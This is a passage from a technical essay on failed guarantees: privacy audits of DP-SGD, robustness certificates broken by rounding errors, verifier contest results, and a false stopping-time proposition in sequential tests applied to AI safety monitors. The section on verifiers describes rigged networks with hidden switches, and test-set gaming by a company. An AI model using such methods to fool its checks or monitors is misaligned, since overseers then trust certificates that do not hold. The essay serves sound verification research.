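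Shuffling gives weaker privacy than independent draws because the other records can reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose that each batch holds 100 records and that every record except the target contributes −1. Every batch without the target then adds up to −100. The target takes a place that another record would have filled, so its batch adds up to −98 if the target contributes +1 and to −99 if its record is blank. In both cases, the attacker can identify the target's batch. With independent draws, the other records carry no information about the target's location.

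Chua and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed amount of noise, shuffling is the more private of the two schemes when ε is large enough, because it has the smaller δ. But a paper that reports the wrong scheme's ε may not be in that range.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, took the settings from two published studies of private models, 101 combinations in all, and audited a simplified version of the training under each. In two-thirds of them, the measured ε was substantially higher than the one for Poisson sampling. For four of the six datasets involved, the largest gaps were:

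| Training data | ε for Poisson sampling | Measured with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (language) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (language) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

An ε of 3 keeps a 1% suspicion below 17%, but an ε of 12.73 would let it rise to 99.97%. One of the two studies reported using shuffling. Annamalai and colleagues found shuffling in the other study's code, though that study didn't mention it.

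These measurements assume an extremely powerful attacker, who sees every noisy update and controls what all the other records contribute. When the attacker controlled only the target's contribution, the measured ε stayed below the claimed one. The results are therefore weak evidence that anyone could extract data from the published models, but they do refute the guarantee, which is supposed to hold against every attacker.

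Small programming choices can widen the gap between claimed and actual privacy. Some programs split the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so each record is always grouped with the same other records. With this order, the actual ε was at least 1.00 when the theoretical ε was 0.1. In a search of public code, Annamalai and colleagues found this order in 2.6% of the relevant files, although that code was for ordinary training without privacy.

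The mismatch is avoidable. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier calculation to repeated passes through the data and built a version of Poisson sampling that works on very large datasets. This version pads small batches with blanks and trims the rare oversized ones. Models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained on shuffled batches with the same noise.

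Practice has been slow to change. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, from May 2026, says that deployed programs still use shuffling, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, from August 2026, reports that many large-scale programs use it because it is more efficient. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) shows that both schemes face the same worst-case limits up to constant factors, though a factor of four is enough to raise ε from 3 to 12.

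### Leaks in the libraries

Even textbook noise can leak when a computer generates it. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers they can represent depend on the numbers' size. Tumult Labs' *Tiny bits matter* gives an example in which a program adds noise to a true value of either 0 or 1. If the value is 1, the result is always a multiple of 2^−53. If it is 0, the result may not be, and an attacker who sees such a result knows the value with certainty. Ilya Mironov described this kind of leak in 2012. Tumult Labs later found it in three open-source privacy libraries, and names Mironov's method as the only way of adding floating-point noise that escapes the problem. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, demonstrated a related attack on Gaussian noise, the type that DP-SGD uses. (Rounding also undermines some robustness certificates,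 and SampCert is a privacy library whose noise generators have machine-checked proofs. Later sections cover both.)

Most bugs that auditors find are more ordinary. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Its tool runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy output, then runs the program on a neighboring dataset but feeds it the recorded outputs. Private data should reach the rest of the program only through those outputs, so any other difference between the runs means data has leaked. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise step differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

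In SmartNoise, for example, the code limited extreme values but then computed its result from the original data, so a single outlier could have an unlimited effect. Synthcity's noise shrank to zero at one setting, so the software published the true value. MOSTLY AI's software made two noisy measurements of the same column but counted the privacy loss from only one, and so reported half the real ε. The JAM algorithm had the correct sensitivity in its authors' research code, and someone seems to have introduced the mistake when moving it to a library.

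Not every fault was serious. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, reveals the exact number of training records, which matters mainly for small datasets. An error in one part of SmartNoise overstated the privacy loss, which is safe but wasteful. Cebere and colleagues found nothing wrong in several libraries, including those from OpenDP and Google. They stopped at the first bug in each algorithm, so their total is a minimum. They also chose well-known libraries instead of a random sample.

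| Claim | Published | Error reported | How | Did the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sparse vector variants are ε-private | 2011–2015 | By 2016, by Lyu and colleagues and others | Counterexamples and rereading the proofs | No, but correct versions exist |
| Backpropagation Clipping has ε = 0.21 at 98.9% accuracy | 2022 | 2022, by Tramèr and colleagues | Attack on trained models | No, though the audit left the theory intact |
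| Shuffled training has the ε of Poisson sampling | From 2016 | 2024, by Chua and colleagues | Calculation, then audits | Not in many common settings |
| Open-source libraries deliver the ε they report | Various | 2026, by Cebere and colleagues | Replay on neighboring datasets | Not for the faulty functions |

### Why an experiment can refute a privacy claim

Tramèr and colleagues could show that the claim was false without reading the proof or the code. Few of the guarantees in earlier sections can be refuted this way. A regret bound "of order D√(SAT)" leaves out a constant, so no finite experiment can contradict it, and Zhang and Ji had to find the false lemma mathematically. A 1% bound on a monitor's miss rate gives a definite number, but it applies to the attacks that the monitor will face in use, which the tester can't sample in advance.

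A privacy guarantee specifies ε and covers every pair of neighboring datasets, so an auditor can choose whichever pair makes the attack easiest, even if it is unrepresentative of real data. The auditor can estimate both probabilities in the definition by running the program many times on each dataset. One set of outputs whose probabilities violate the inequality is enough to disprove the guarantee.

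The number of training runs limits what an audit can show. Suppose an attack correctly classifies all of 1,000 models trained with the target and 1,000 trained without it. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and the true positive rate as low as 99.7%. The audit therefore shows only that ε is above ln(0.997/0.003) ≈ 5.8. Refuting a false claim of ε = 8 would take about 9,000 models of each kind. For a large model, even a few training runs may be too expensive. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) offers a less expensive method that works during training and about doubles the computation.

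Passing an audit is weak evidence that a guarantee is true, because a better attack might have succeeded. Cebere and colleagues warn that their tool can miss a bug that appears only with certain data or in one run out of 10,000. In one of Annamalai and colleagues' experiments, on pictures of clothing, shuffled training with a claimed ε of 1.0 passed the audit with the weakest attacker, but the audit with the strongest attacker showed that ε was at least 4.06.

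## Robustness certificates that did not hold

A *robustness certificate* is a claim that no change to an input within a given distance alters a classifier's output. Researchers want certificates because an attacker can usually make a classifier mislabel a photograph with changes too small for people to see. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had no proof. A certificate covers every change within the distance, including those that no known attack would find. A certificate for a safety monitor would mean that an attacker couldn't avoid an alarm by making small changes to an input.

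A single altered input can refute a robustness certificate, whereas a privacy audit may need thousands of trained models. Researchers have found such inputs for several kinds of certificate. The theorems behind these certificates are correct, but they assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the results of their calculations.

### Searching or bounding

The distance can be the largest change to any pixel value or the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 1 can change one value from black to white, or 100 values by 0.1 each.

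An *exact verifier* translates the network and the allowed distance into a system of equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for an input that changes the label, and either returns one or reports that none exists. This is slow, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

Bounding verifiers are faster. They compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can output. Suppose the correct label's lead over its closest rival is a − b + 0.1, where the neurons a and b both copy an input x, so the lead is always 0.1. If x can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, a verifier that tracks only ranges has to allow for a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, which would make the lead −0.1. It therefore can't certify the input, even though no allowed change to x alters the label. If the verifier splits the range of x into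 four equal parts, a and b can differ by at most 0.05 within each part, so it can show that the lead is always at least 0.05 and certify the input.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids analyzing the network at all. It adds random noise to the image many times, has the network label each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise at each pixel value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two possible labels and the network gives one of them to a share of at least p of all noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common label then stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

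R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For a noise level of 0.5 and a p of at least 0.99,

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The formula assumes the worst network consistent with the known p, one that separates the two labels with a flat boundary. If 1% of the noise crosses that boundary, the image must be 2.326 standard deviations from it, which is a distance of 1.16 when σ = 0.5. An attacker who moves the image that far toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where half of the noisy copies get each label. With more than two labels, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper limit on the share of noisy copies that get the runner-up label.

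Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on a sample. Researchers typically have the network label 100,000 noisy copies of the input, then compute a lower confidence bound for p at the 99.9% level. For that bound to reach 0.99, about 99,100 of the copies must get the same label. If all 100,000 do, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, using the same formula as for a monitor with no test failures. A sample of this size therefore can't certify a radius above 3.81σ, which is 1.91 here.

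The remaining 0.1% is sampling error, which every such certificate has. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes it as the chance that an image is falsely certified. If researchers certify 10,000 test images, they should expect up to ten false certificates even when nothing else goes wrong.

Smoothing requires no assumptions about the network, so it works on very large networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still uses the same bounds for this kind of noise.

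### Why rounding matters

The limited precision that lets privacy noise leak also makes sums inexact. The common "double precision" format keeps about 16 significant digits. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. The exact value of 10^20 + 2,020 − 10^20 is 2,020, but a computer that works from left to right gets zero, because 2,020 is too small to change the stored value of 10^20. If it subtracts first, it gets the right answer.

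A neural network adds up millions of products in an order that depends on the software and the chip. The verifier does its own sums, often in a different order, so rounding can make its result differ both from the theorem and from what the network does when someone runs it.

### Attacks at the edge of the certified distance

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier from 2019. They took certified images and dimmed each one until it barely passed verification. They used the verifier to find the image within the allowed distance where the correct label had its smallest lead. They then tried random changes to that image of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value, until rounding errors in the network flipped the label.

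Jia and Rinard tested 64 images, half of them handwritten digits and half small color photographs, on five common ways of running a network. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations, or 26%. It worked best on Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds more coarsely, where it succeeded for 32 of the 64 images. The errors were small, and the largest lead the attack overcame was only 0.00032. The 26% rate is also a poor guide to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved theirs to the edge of what the verifier would certify.

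Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images instead. For neural network verifiers, they searched for a small change that flips the label, then ran the verifier to see whether it would certify the image as robust at exactly that distance. The attacks should never have succeeded, or almost never against randomized smoothing.

| What they attacked | Success rate | With a strict measure of distance |
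|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for digits, exact formula | Up to 23% | Up to 0.16% |
| Very small network, certified by β-CROWN (a bounding verifier) | 2.6% (53 of 2,078) | Not tested |
| Small ordinary network, certified by an exact verifier | 15.8% (1,531 of 9,671) | Not tested |
| Randomized smoothing on digits | Up to 21% | Not tested |

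The last column matters because a computer also rounds when it calculates the distance between two images. In the strict version, Jin and colleagues counted a success only if the true distance was certain to be within the certified radius. Most of the successes against linear classifiers then disappeared, and many of the other successes might also disappear under the strict version.

Real violations can be tiny. For one digit image, the certified radius of about 1.16 was wrong only in the 13th decimal place, which would not matter to a user. But rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the length of the sums. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose radius was off by about 1,000, and they found others for which subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 wasn't enough. A small margin may well be adequate for an ordinary network, but it doesn't prove that the label is safe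 within the reduced radius.

The paper proposes *interval arithmetic* as a remedy, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the limits outward. The attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded when interval arithmetic was used. Some bounding verifiers already use it.

### Networks built to fool the verifier

The violations are much larger if the attacker also designs the network. Zombori and colleagues built a neuron that adds a huge number, its negative and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solvers behind MIPVerify added the numbers in another order, so the 1 was lost to rounding and they got 0. The neuron therefore works as a switch that the verifier always evaluates as off.

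They added this switch to a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network outputs the next digit up, so a 3 becomes a 4. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can always turn the switch on, so the true error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

A weight of 10^17 would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network. Zombori and colleagues showed that a builder can spread such a weight over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, each needs to multiply by only about 2.1 to reach 2^54, the smallest value they tested.

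Zombori and colleagues also found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion defends against this trick. The huge numbers then no longer cancel, while accuracy on ordinary digits stays at 98.11%. This permanently disables the switch in about half of all cases. In one case where the switch still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks would get around the defense.

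Smoothing has a similar weakness, which Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrated with a few lines of code. Their classifier takes a single number x and outputs 1 if the computer finds that

(x − a) + a = x

for a fixed number a, here 210/255. In exact arithmetic this is always true. On a computer, it is true for practically every x that came from adding noise to a, but for only 46% of those that came from adding noise to 0. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs 1 at a and 0 at 0. These points are 0.82 apart, yet the standard procedure with a noise level of 0.5 certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, and 1.9 with a tighter confidence bound.

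The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of similar images. The same noisy copy could have come from either image, so the labels given to one image's noisy copies carry information about the other image. Rounding removes most of this overlap, because each starting value leaves its own pattern in the last digits. Voráček and Hein calculate that, for a suitable pair of similar images with 3,072 pixel values each, the probability that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other is at most about 2 in 10 million.

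With whole images, the certified radius can be more than 40 times too large. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that gets a certified radius of 3.81 at a chosen image, although raising 512 random pixel values by 1/255, a distance of less than 0.09, changes its output. They also describe how a company could exploit this if it knew the test images in advance. It could combine an ordinary network with a component that recognizes those images, and get perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 of them, even though each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers programmed cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

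### A repair that costs almost nothing

Voráček and Hein solve this by rounding each noisy pixel to a fixed grid before it enters the network, which erases the telltale digits. They also calculate the probability of each grid value to high precision and use random integers to draw from these probabilities, rather than generating the noise with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their only assumption about the computer's randomness is that it can simulate a fair coin toss.

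In their example, the repaired method certifies a radius of 0.6, which is safely below 0.82. The repair raises the time per image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds for small color photographs and from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds for ImageNet. These times depend on using one set of random noise for all images. Drawing new noise for each image takes 31.7 and 129 seconds, respectively. Reusing noise doesn't raise the 0.1% risk for any single image, but one unlucky draw could produce false certificates for many images at once.

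On 500 test photographs, the share with a correct and certified label differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the old and new methods. This suggests that the old certificates for honestly trained networks were about right. Since the repair adds so little overhead for images, there is little reason to rely on the old certificates.

| Claim | Published | Error reported | How | Did the conclusion survive? |
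|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify determines exactly whether a label can change | 2019 | 2020, by Jia and Rinard; 2021, by Zombori and colleagues | Search at the edge of the allowed distance; network with a hidden switch | Not for borderline images or rigged networks |
| β-CROWN certifies only safe distances | 2021 | 2022, by Jin and colleagues | Search for label changes at the certified distance | Not for 2.6% of the images attacked |
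| Smoothing gives a safe radius | 2019 | 2022, by Jin and colleagues and by Voráček and Hein | Search near the radius; classifier that detects rounding | The theorem did, and a repair makes the code sound |

### Wrong answers in the verifiers' contest

These attacks show that verifiers can give wrong answers, but not how often they do so on problems that weren't designed to fool them. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest that began in 2020. Each verifier gets a network, a property and a time limit, and reports whether the property holds. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it.

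Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the contest's main track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 0% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
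| Bright, NNV and n2v together | 5,716 | 0 | 0% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

Agate is an early version of a tool still in development. It received no credit for any counterexamples, so many of its 955 faults may be correct reports of a violation without a usable counterexample. The other 12 tools together had 180 faults, or 0.7% of their answers, and 140 of these came from NeuralSAT and nnenum on one set of problems. The published totals don't separate false proofs, which are the dangerous kind of error, from missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with no recorded faults, is "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote its code from a person's instructions.

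The error rate depends heavily on how the organizers treat rounding. In 2025 they found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one type of hardware but not on another, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results. The seven tools made 62 errors, about 0.5% of their answers, when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly. They made 495, or 3.8%, when it could fall short of violating it by up to one millionth. Most of the difference came from SobolBox, whose errors rose from 55 to 437.

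The lenient rule was logically flawed because one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed version. In 2026, only a counterexample that violated the property exactly in a fixed software environment could count against a tool that had reported a proof. Counterexamples that fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earned points. The rates for the two years aren't comparable because the rule changed and there were more tools and problems.

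Both years' counts also omit any case where a tool wrongly reported that a property holds and no other tool found a counterexample, because the organizers never learn of such errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks whose counterexamples are known in advance. The networks were trained to give wrong labels at chosen points and correct, stable labels almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks wouldn't find the 206 planted counterexamples.

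The 2026 contest included 60 problems from a version of this benchmark. NeuralSAT had eight faults on these problems, and α,β-CROWN had one, its only fault in the main track. The five other tools that solved any of the problems had no faults, but most of them left many problems undecided. CORA, for instance, solved 14 and found no counterexamples. The benchmark is therefore more useful for testing the strongest tools than for testing those that seldom reach an answer on hard problems.

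### Proofs that a separate program can check

A tool has to show a counterexample when it reports a violation, but it can report a proof without showing it. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to output their proofs. In the example with a and b, the proof would consist of the four parts of the range and the smallest possible lead in each. A much simpler program could use exact fractions to check that the parts cover the whole range and that every lead is positive. The verifier could then use fast, imprecise arithmetic to find the proof, because a rounding error would at worst produce a proof that the simpler program rejects.

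Another option is to prove the certifying program itself correct in a proof assistant. Users then wouldn't need to check each answer, but the proof would have to cover every part of a large, frequently updated program, including how it rounds. Checking the proof of each answer is probably more practical for the fastest verifiers, which rely on graphics processors and commercial solvers.

Neither approach helps if the network runs differently from the one in the proof. Suppose a network contains the sum 2^30 + 1 − 2^30. The exact result is 1, and double precision also gives 1. In single precision, which many graphics processors use to run networks, adding from left to right gives 0. A malicious builder can connect this sum to a switch, so that the classifier behaves as certified on one machine and swaps its labels on another. Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors will certify the network,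 because its proof applies to exact arithmetic.

To rule this out, the proof has to cover the number format and order of operations on the deployed machine, and changing the chip or software library can invalidate it. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which ways of running a network a verifier's results apply to. They also suggest limiting networks to a coarse grid of values so that every machine gets exactly the same result, though researchers know less about how to train such networks to resist attacks.

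## A false-alarm guarantee that failed for monitors that can stop at any time

A bound from 300 test cases or a certificate for one image is calculated once, but a safety monitor usually runs with no fixed end, and its operators act as soon as the results look bad enough. Tests designed for a fixed number of cases give too many false alarms when used this way. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a common test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. The rate rose to 12% when the analyst could also stop early at three points.

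Henzi and Ziegel proposed a test that compares two forecasters, of rain for example, and can be stopped at any time. The mathematics is the same for a monitor. One of their guarantees was false for forecasts made more than one step ahead.

### Evidence that behaves like a gambler's money

Suppose a classifier flags at most 10% of an AI agent's actions while the agent behaves normally, whatever happened before. A monitor starts with evidence of 1. It multiplies the evidence by 3 after each flagged action and by 7/9 after each unflagged one. If the agent behaves normally, the expected factor is at most

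0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler who bets everything on each round of a fair game. If the agent starts to misbehave and the classifier flags 30% of its actions, the evidence tends to grow. Three flags in a row raise it from 1 to 27.

Evidence of this kind is an *e-value*, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the agent behaves normally. Large e-values are rare under the hypothesis because of *Markov's inequality*, which takes one line to derive. The evidence e is never negative, so the cases in which it reaches 20 contribute at least 20 × P(e ≥ 20) to its expected value:

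20 × P(e ≥ 20) ≤ expected value of e ≤ 1

P(e ≥ 20) ≤ 1/20 = 5%

This holds for evidence at one fixed time. A monitor that raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20 checks the evidence after every action, which can make a false alarm much more likely. For example, if the evidence is drawn independently each day and is 20 with probability 5% and zero otherwise, its expected value is 1 on every day, but the chance that it reaches 20 at least once in 100 days is 99.4%.

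The monitor therefore needs a stronger property that holds at every *stopping time*. A stopping time is a rule for deciding whether to stop now using only what has happened so far. "Stop when the evidence first reaches 20" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the evidence falls" is not, because it requires knowledge of the future. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) uses the term *e-process* for evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time.

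The evidence in the flagging example has this property. Stopping is the same as multiplying the evidence by 1 from then on, so the monitor is like a gambler who can only choose between fair bets and no bet, and who therefore can't expect to make a profit. Given everything known so far, the expected evidence after the next action is never more than the current evidence. Mathematicians call such a process a *supermartingale*.

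Now let the monitor stop when the evidence first reaches 20, or at a deadline if that never happens. The evidence at the stop is at least 20 exactly when the monitor has raised an alarm, so Markov's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%. The deadline can be as late as one likes. The result is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved for supermartingales in 1939:

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

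### The test for two forecasters

Henzi and Ziegel's hypothesis is that forecaster A is at least as good as forecaster B on every day, given what was known when they made their forecasts. Let A's probability of rain be p and B's be q, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. One way to score a forecast is the squared error, S(p, y) = (p − y)², where lower is better. If p is less than q, a single day's e-value is

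1 + λ × (S(p, y) − S(q, y)) / |S(p, 0) − S(q, 0)|

The analyst stakes a share λ of the evidence, between 0 and 1, on B. If A forecasts a 25% chance of rain and B forecasts 75%, the e-value is 1 + λ when it rains and 1 − λ when it stays dry. Its expected value is at most 1 when the true probability of rain is at most 50%, which is also when A's forecast is at least as good as B's.

For forecasts one day ahead, the analyst multiplies the daily e-values, and the product is a supermartingale. For forecasts h days ahead, the analyst places new bets before knowing the results of earlier ones. If h is 2 and the weather on days 3 and 4 is always the same, two bets that each double the evidence with a win will both win or both lose. The product is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2.

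Henzi and Ziegel avoid this by sorting the forecasts into h groups. For h = 2, one group contains the forecasts for odd days and the other contains those for even days. Within a group, each result arrives before the analyst must place the next bet. The evidence is the average of the h products, and its expected value is at most 1 on any fixed day. Henzi and Ziegel also claimed in Proposition 2 that the expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time.

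### A fair coin and a choice of two days

She and Wang's proof-checking software, which a later section covers, found a small counterexample to this claim. A fair coin decides whether days 3 and 4 are both rainy or both dry. Two days before each, A forecasts a 25% chance of rain and B forecasts 75%, so both are equally good and the hypothesis holds. (Every day from day 5 on can be dry, which favors A.) The analyst places one bet, on day 2, staking everything in the even-day group on B's forecast for day 4.

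On day 3, that bet is still open and both products are 1, so their average, the evidence, is 1. On day 4, the even-day product becomes 2 or 0 while the odd-day product stays at 1, so the evidence becomes 1.5 or 0.5. The analyst stops on day 3 if that day is dry and on day 4 otherwise.

| Weather on both days | Probability | Evidence on day 3 | Evidence on day 4 | Day of the stop | Evidence at the stop | Evidence one day after the stop |
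|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected value | | 1 | 1 | | 1.25 | 1 |

The expected evidence is 1 on day 3 and 1 on day 4, but 5/4 when the analyst stops. The stopping rule is legitimate, since it uses only the weather on day 3. From that weather the analyst can tell how the open bet will end, and can therefore stop before a loss shows up in the evidence but wait for a win to show up.

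The two days don't have to match perfectly. If day 4 has a 70% chance of repeating day 3's weather, the same rule gives an expected value of 1.1. The example is plausible because real weather tends to persist from one day to the next.

### The failing step

In the 2021 preprint of the paper, the proof adds up the possible stopping days. Write τ for the day of the stop and e_t for the evidence on day t. The proof says, in words:

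expected e_τ = sum over t of the expected value of [(expected e_t, given what is known on day t) × (1 if τ = t, otherwise 0)] ≤ 1

The equality is correct, but as She and Wang explain, the inequality requires the inner expected value to be at most 1. On day t the analyst already knows e_t, so its expected value given that knowledge is e_t itself. The step therefore assumes that the evidence never exceeds 1, in which case no monitor would raise an alarm. Henzi and Ziegel had proved only that e_t is at most 1 on average over all possible weather outcomes.

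The journal version justifies the claim differently, by calling the averaged evidence a supermartingale. This is true for h = 1, but not in the example with h = 2, where the evidence is 1 after a rainy day 3 and is certain to rise to 1.5 the next day.

An analyst who stops can't withdraw bets that are still open, so the evidence at the stopping time depends on future observations. The false proposition doesn't account for this, although the journal article explains it just below.

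### How far the false-alarm rate can rise

With an expected value of 5/4, Markov's inequality gives a weaker limit:

P(e_τ ≥ 20) ≤ (5/4) / 20 = 6.25%

The coin example never produces a false alarm at this threshold, because the evidence never exceeds 1.5. The example refutes the claim about the expected value, but it doesn't show that a monitor would exceed its 5% limit.

A longer example does, still with h = 2, in which a winning bet multiplies its group's product and a losing bet reduces it to zero.

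1. Rain on day 3 has probability 1/16, and day 4 always has the same weather. The bets on both days pay 16. With probability 1/16, both products reach 16, and otherwise both fall to zero.
2. After two rainy days, rain on day 5 has probability 2/3, and the bet on it pays 1.5. If it rains, the odd-day product rises to 24. Its average with the other product, 16, is 20, so the monitor raises an alarm.
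3. Day 6 always has the opposite weather to day 5, and the bet on rain pays 2.5. If day 5 was dry, the odd-day product is zero but the even-day product rises to 40. The average is again 20, and the monitor raises an alarm.

Every bet was fair or unfavorable when the analyst placed it two days ahead, so the hypothesis holds throughout. Yet the monitor raises a false alarm whenever day 3 is rainy, which happens with probability 1/16 (6.25%).

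The expected value can also go far above 5/4. Suppose the analyst keeps betting to double the even-day product, can predict each result one day early, and stops as soon as a loss is certain. With at most N such bets, the expected evidence at the stop is 1 + N/4. For N = 76 this is 20, so Markov's inequality no longer limits the probability that the evidence reaches 20.

The false-alarm rate is still at most 10% for h = 2, however, and at most 5% times h in general. The average of two products can reach 20 only if at least one of them does. Each product is a supermartingale on its own two-day schedule, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Choe and Ramdas prove the underlying principle that a limit on the *probability* of an event at any stopping time still holds when the person who decides to stop has extra information, but a limit on an *expected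 value* may not.

### The correction

Henzi and Ziegel posted the paper in March 2021, and the journal *Biometrika* accepted it that September. They submitted *Correction to: 'Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance'* (2022) on July 1, 2022, without saying who had noticed the error or how. It contains a counterexample much like the coin, in which the expected value can come close to 1.5. The proposition was false as stated for every h above 1, and it survives in a modified form:

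expected value of e_(τ+h−1) ≤ 1

The analyst may still choose the stopping day freely but has to read the evidence h − 1 days later. By then, every bet placed before the stop has been settled, and no later bet has paid out. As the last column of the table shows, after a dry day 3 the analyst has to count the loss on day 4, and the expected value returns to 1.

The paper's empirical results didn't change, because the case study on rain forecasts at four airports used no early stopping and the simulations with longer lags used a stricter stopping rule. That rule allows for the worst possible results of the open bets. For example, if an open bet could halve its group's product, the evidence has to reach 40 before the analyst may stop. A *p-value* that the paper offered for continuous use was also invalid for h above 1, and the correction adjusts it in the same way.

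### Monitors whose labels arrive late

A monitor has the same problem if it relies on labels that take time to produce. Suppose a company uses the test to check whether a new monitor predicts harmful actions better than the current one. It samples one action a day, and human reviewers decide a week later whether that action was harmful, so h is 7. Meanwhile, the staff see other actions from the same attack, which hint at the pending labels. If they declare a result as soon as the evidence reaches 20, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

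Under the corrected proposition, the company can choose a day to stop but must wait six more days before reading the evidence. That delay is tolerable when choosing between two monitors, but it is a serious limitation for an alarm meant to interrupt an attack. The company could pause the agent at once and treat the alarm as provisional until the labels arrive, though the 5% limit would then cover only confirmed alarms, not pauses.

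The company could also use the stricter stopping rule, which needs no delay but may need much more evidence. If the open bets stake everything, no amount of evidence is enough. Alternatively, the company could watch the seven products separately and raise an alarm when any of them reaches 140. By Ville's inequality, each product has at most a 1/140 chance of causing a false alarm, so the total chance is at most 5%.

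Besides delaying the test, late labels increase the number of labels it needs. If each label multiplied the evidence by 1.1, a single product would pass 20 after 32 labels. With seven groups, each label would multiply only one of the seven products, and their average would pass 20 after 220 labels. Henzi and Ziegel also found in simulations that the test detects differences less often at longer lags.

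### Whether later work relied on the false claim

The closest successors didn't need the 2021 claim. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, in *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration*, developed tests of whether events occur as often as a forecaster predicts, and Choe and Ramdas had published a method for comparing forecasters. According to Choe and Ramdas, both of these methods and Henzi and Ziegel's original test implicitly rely on limits on probabilities, which remain valid when the analyst has extra information. Some other paper that cites the 2021 claim could still contain a mistake.

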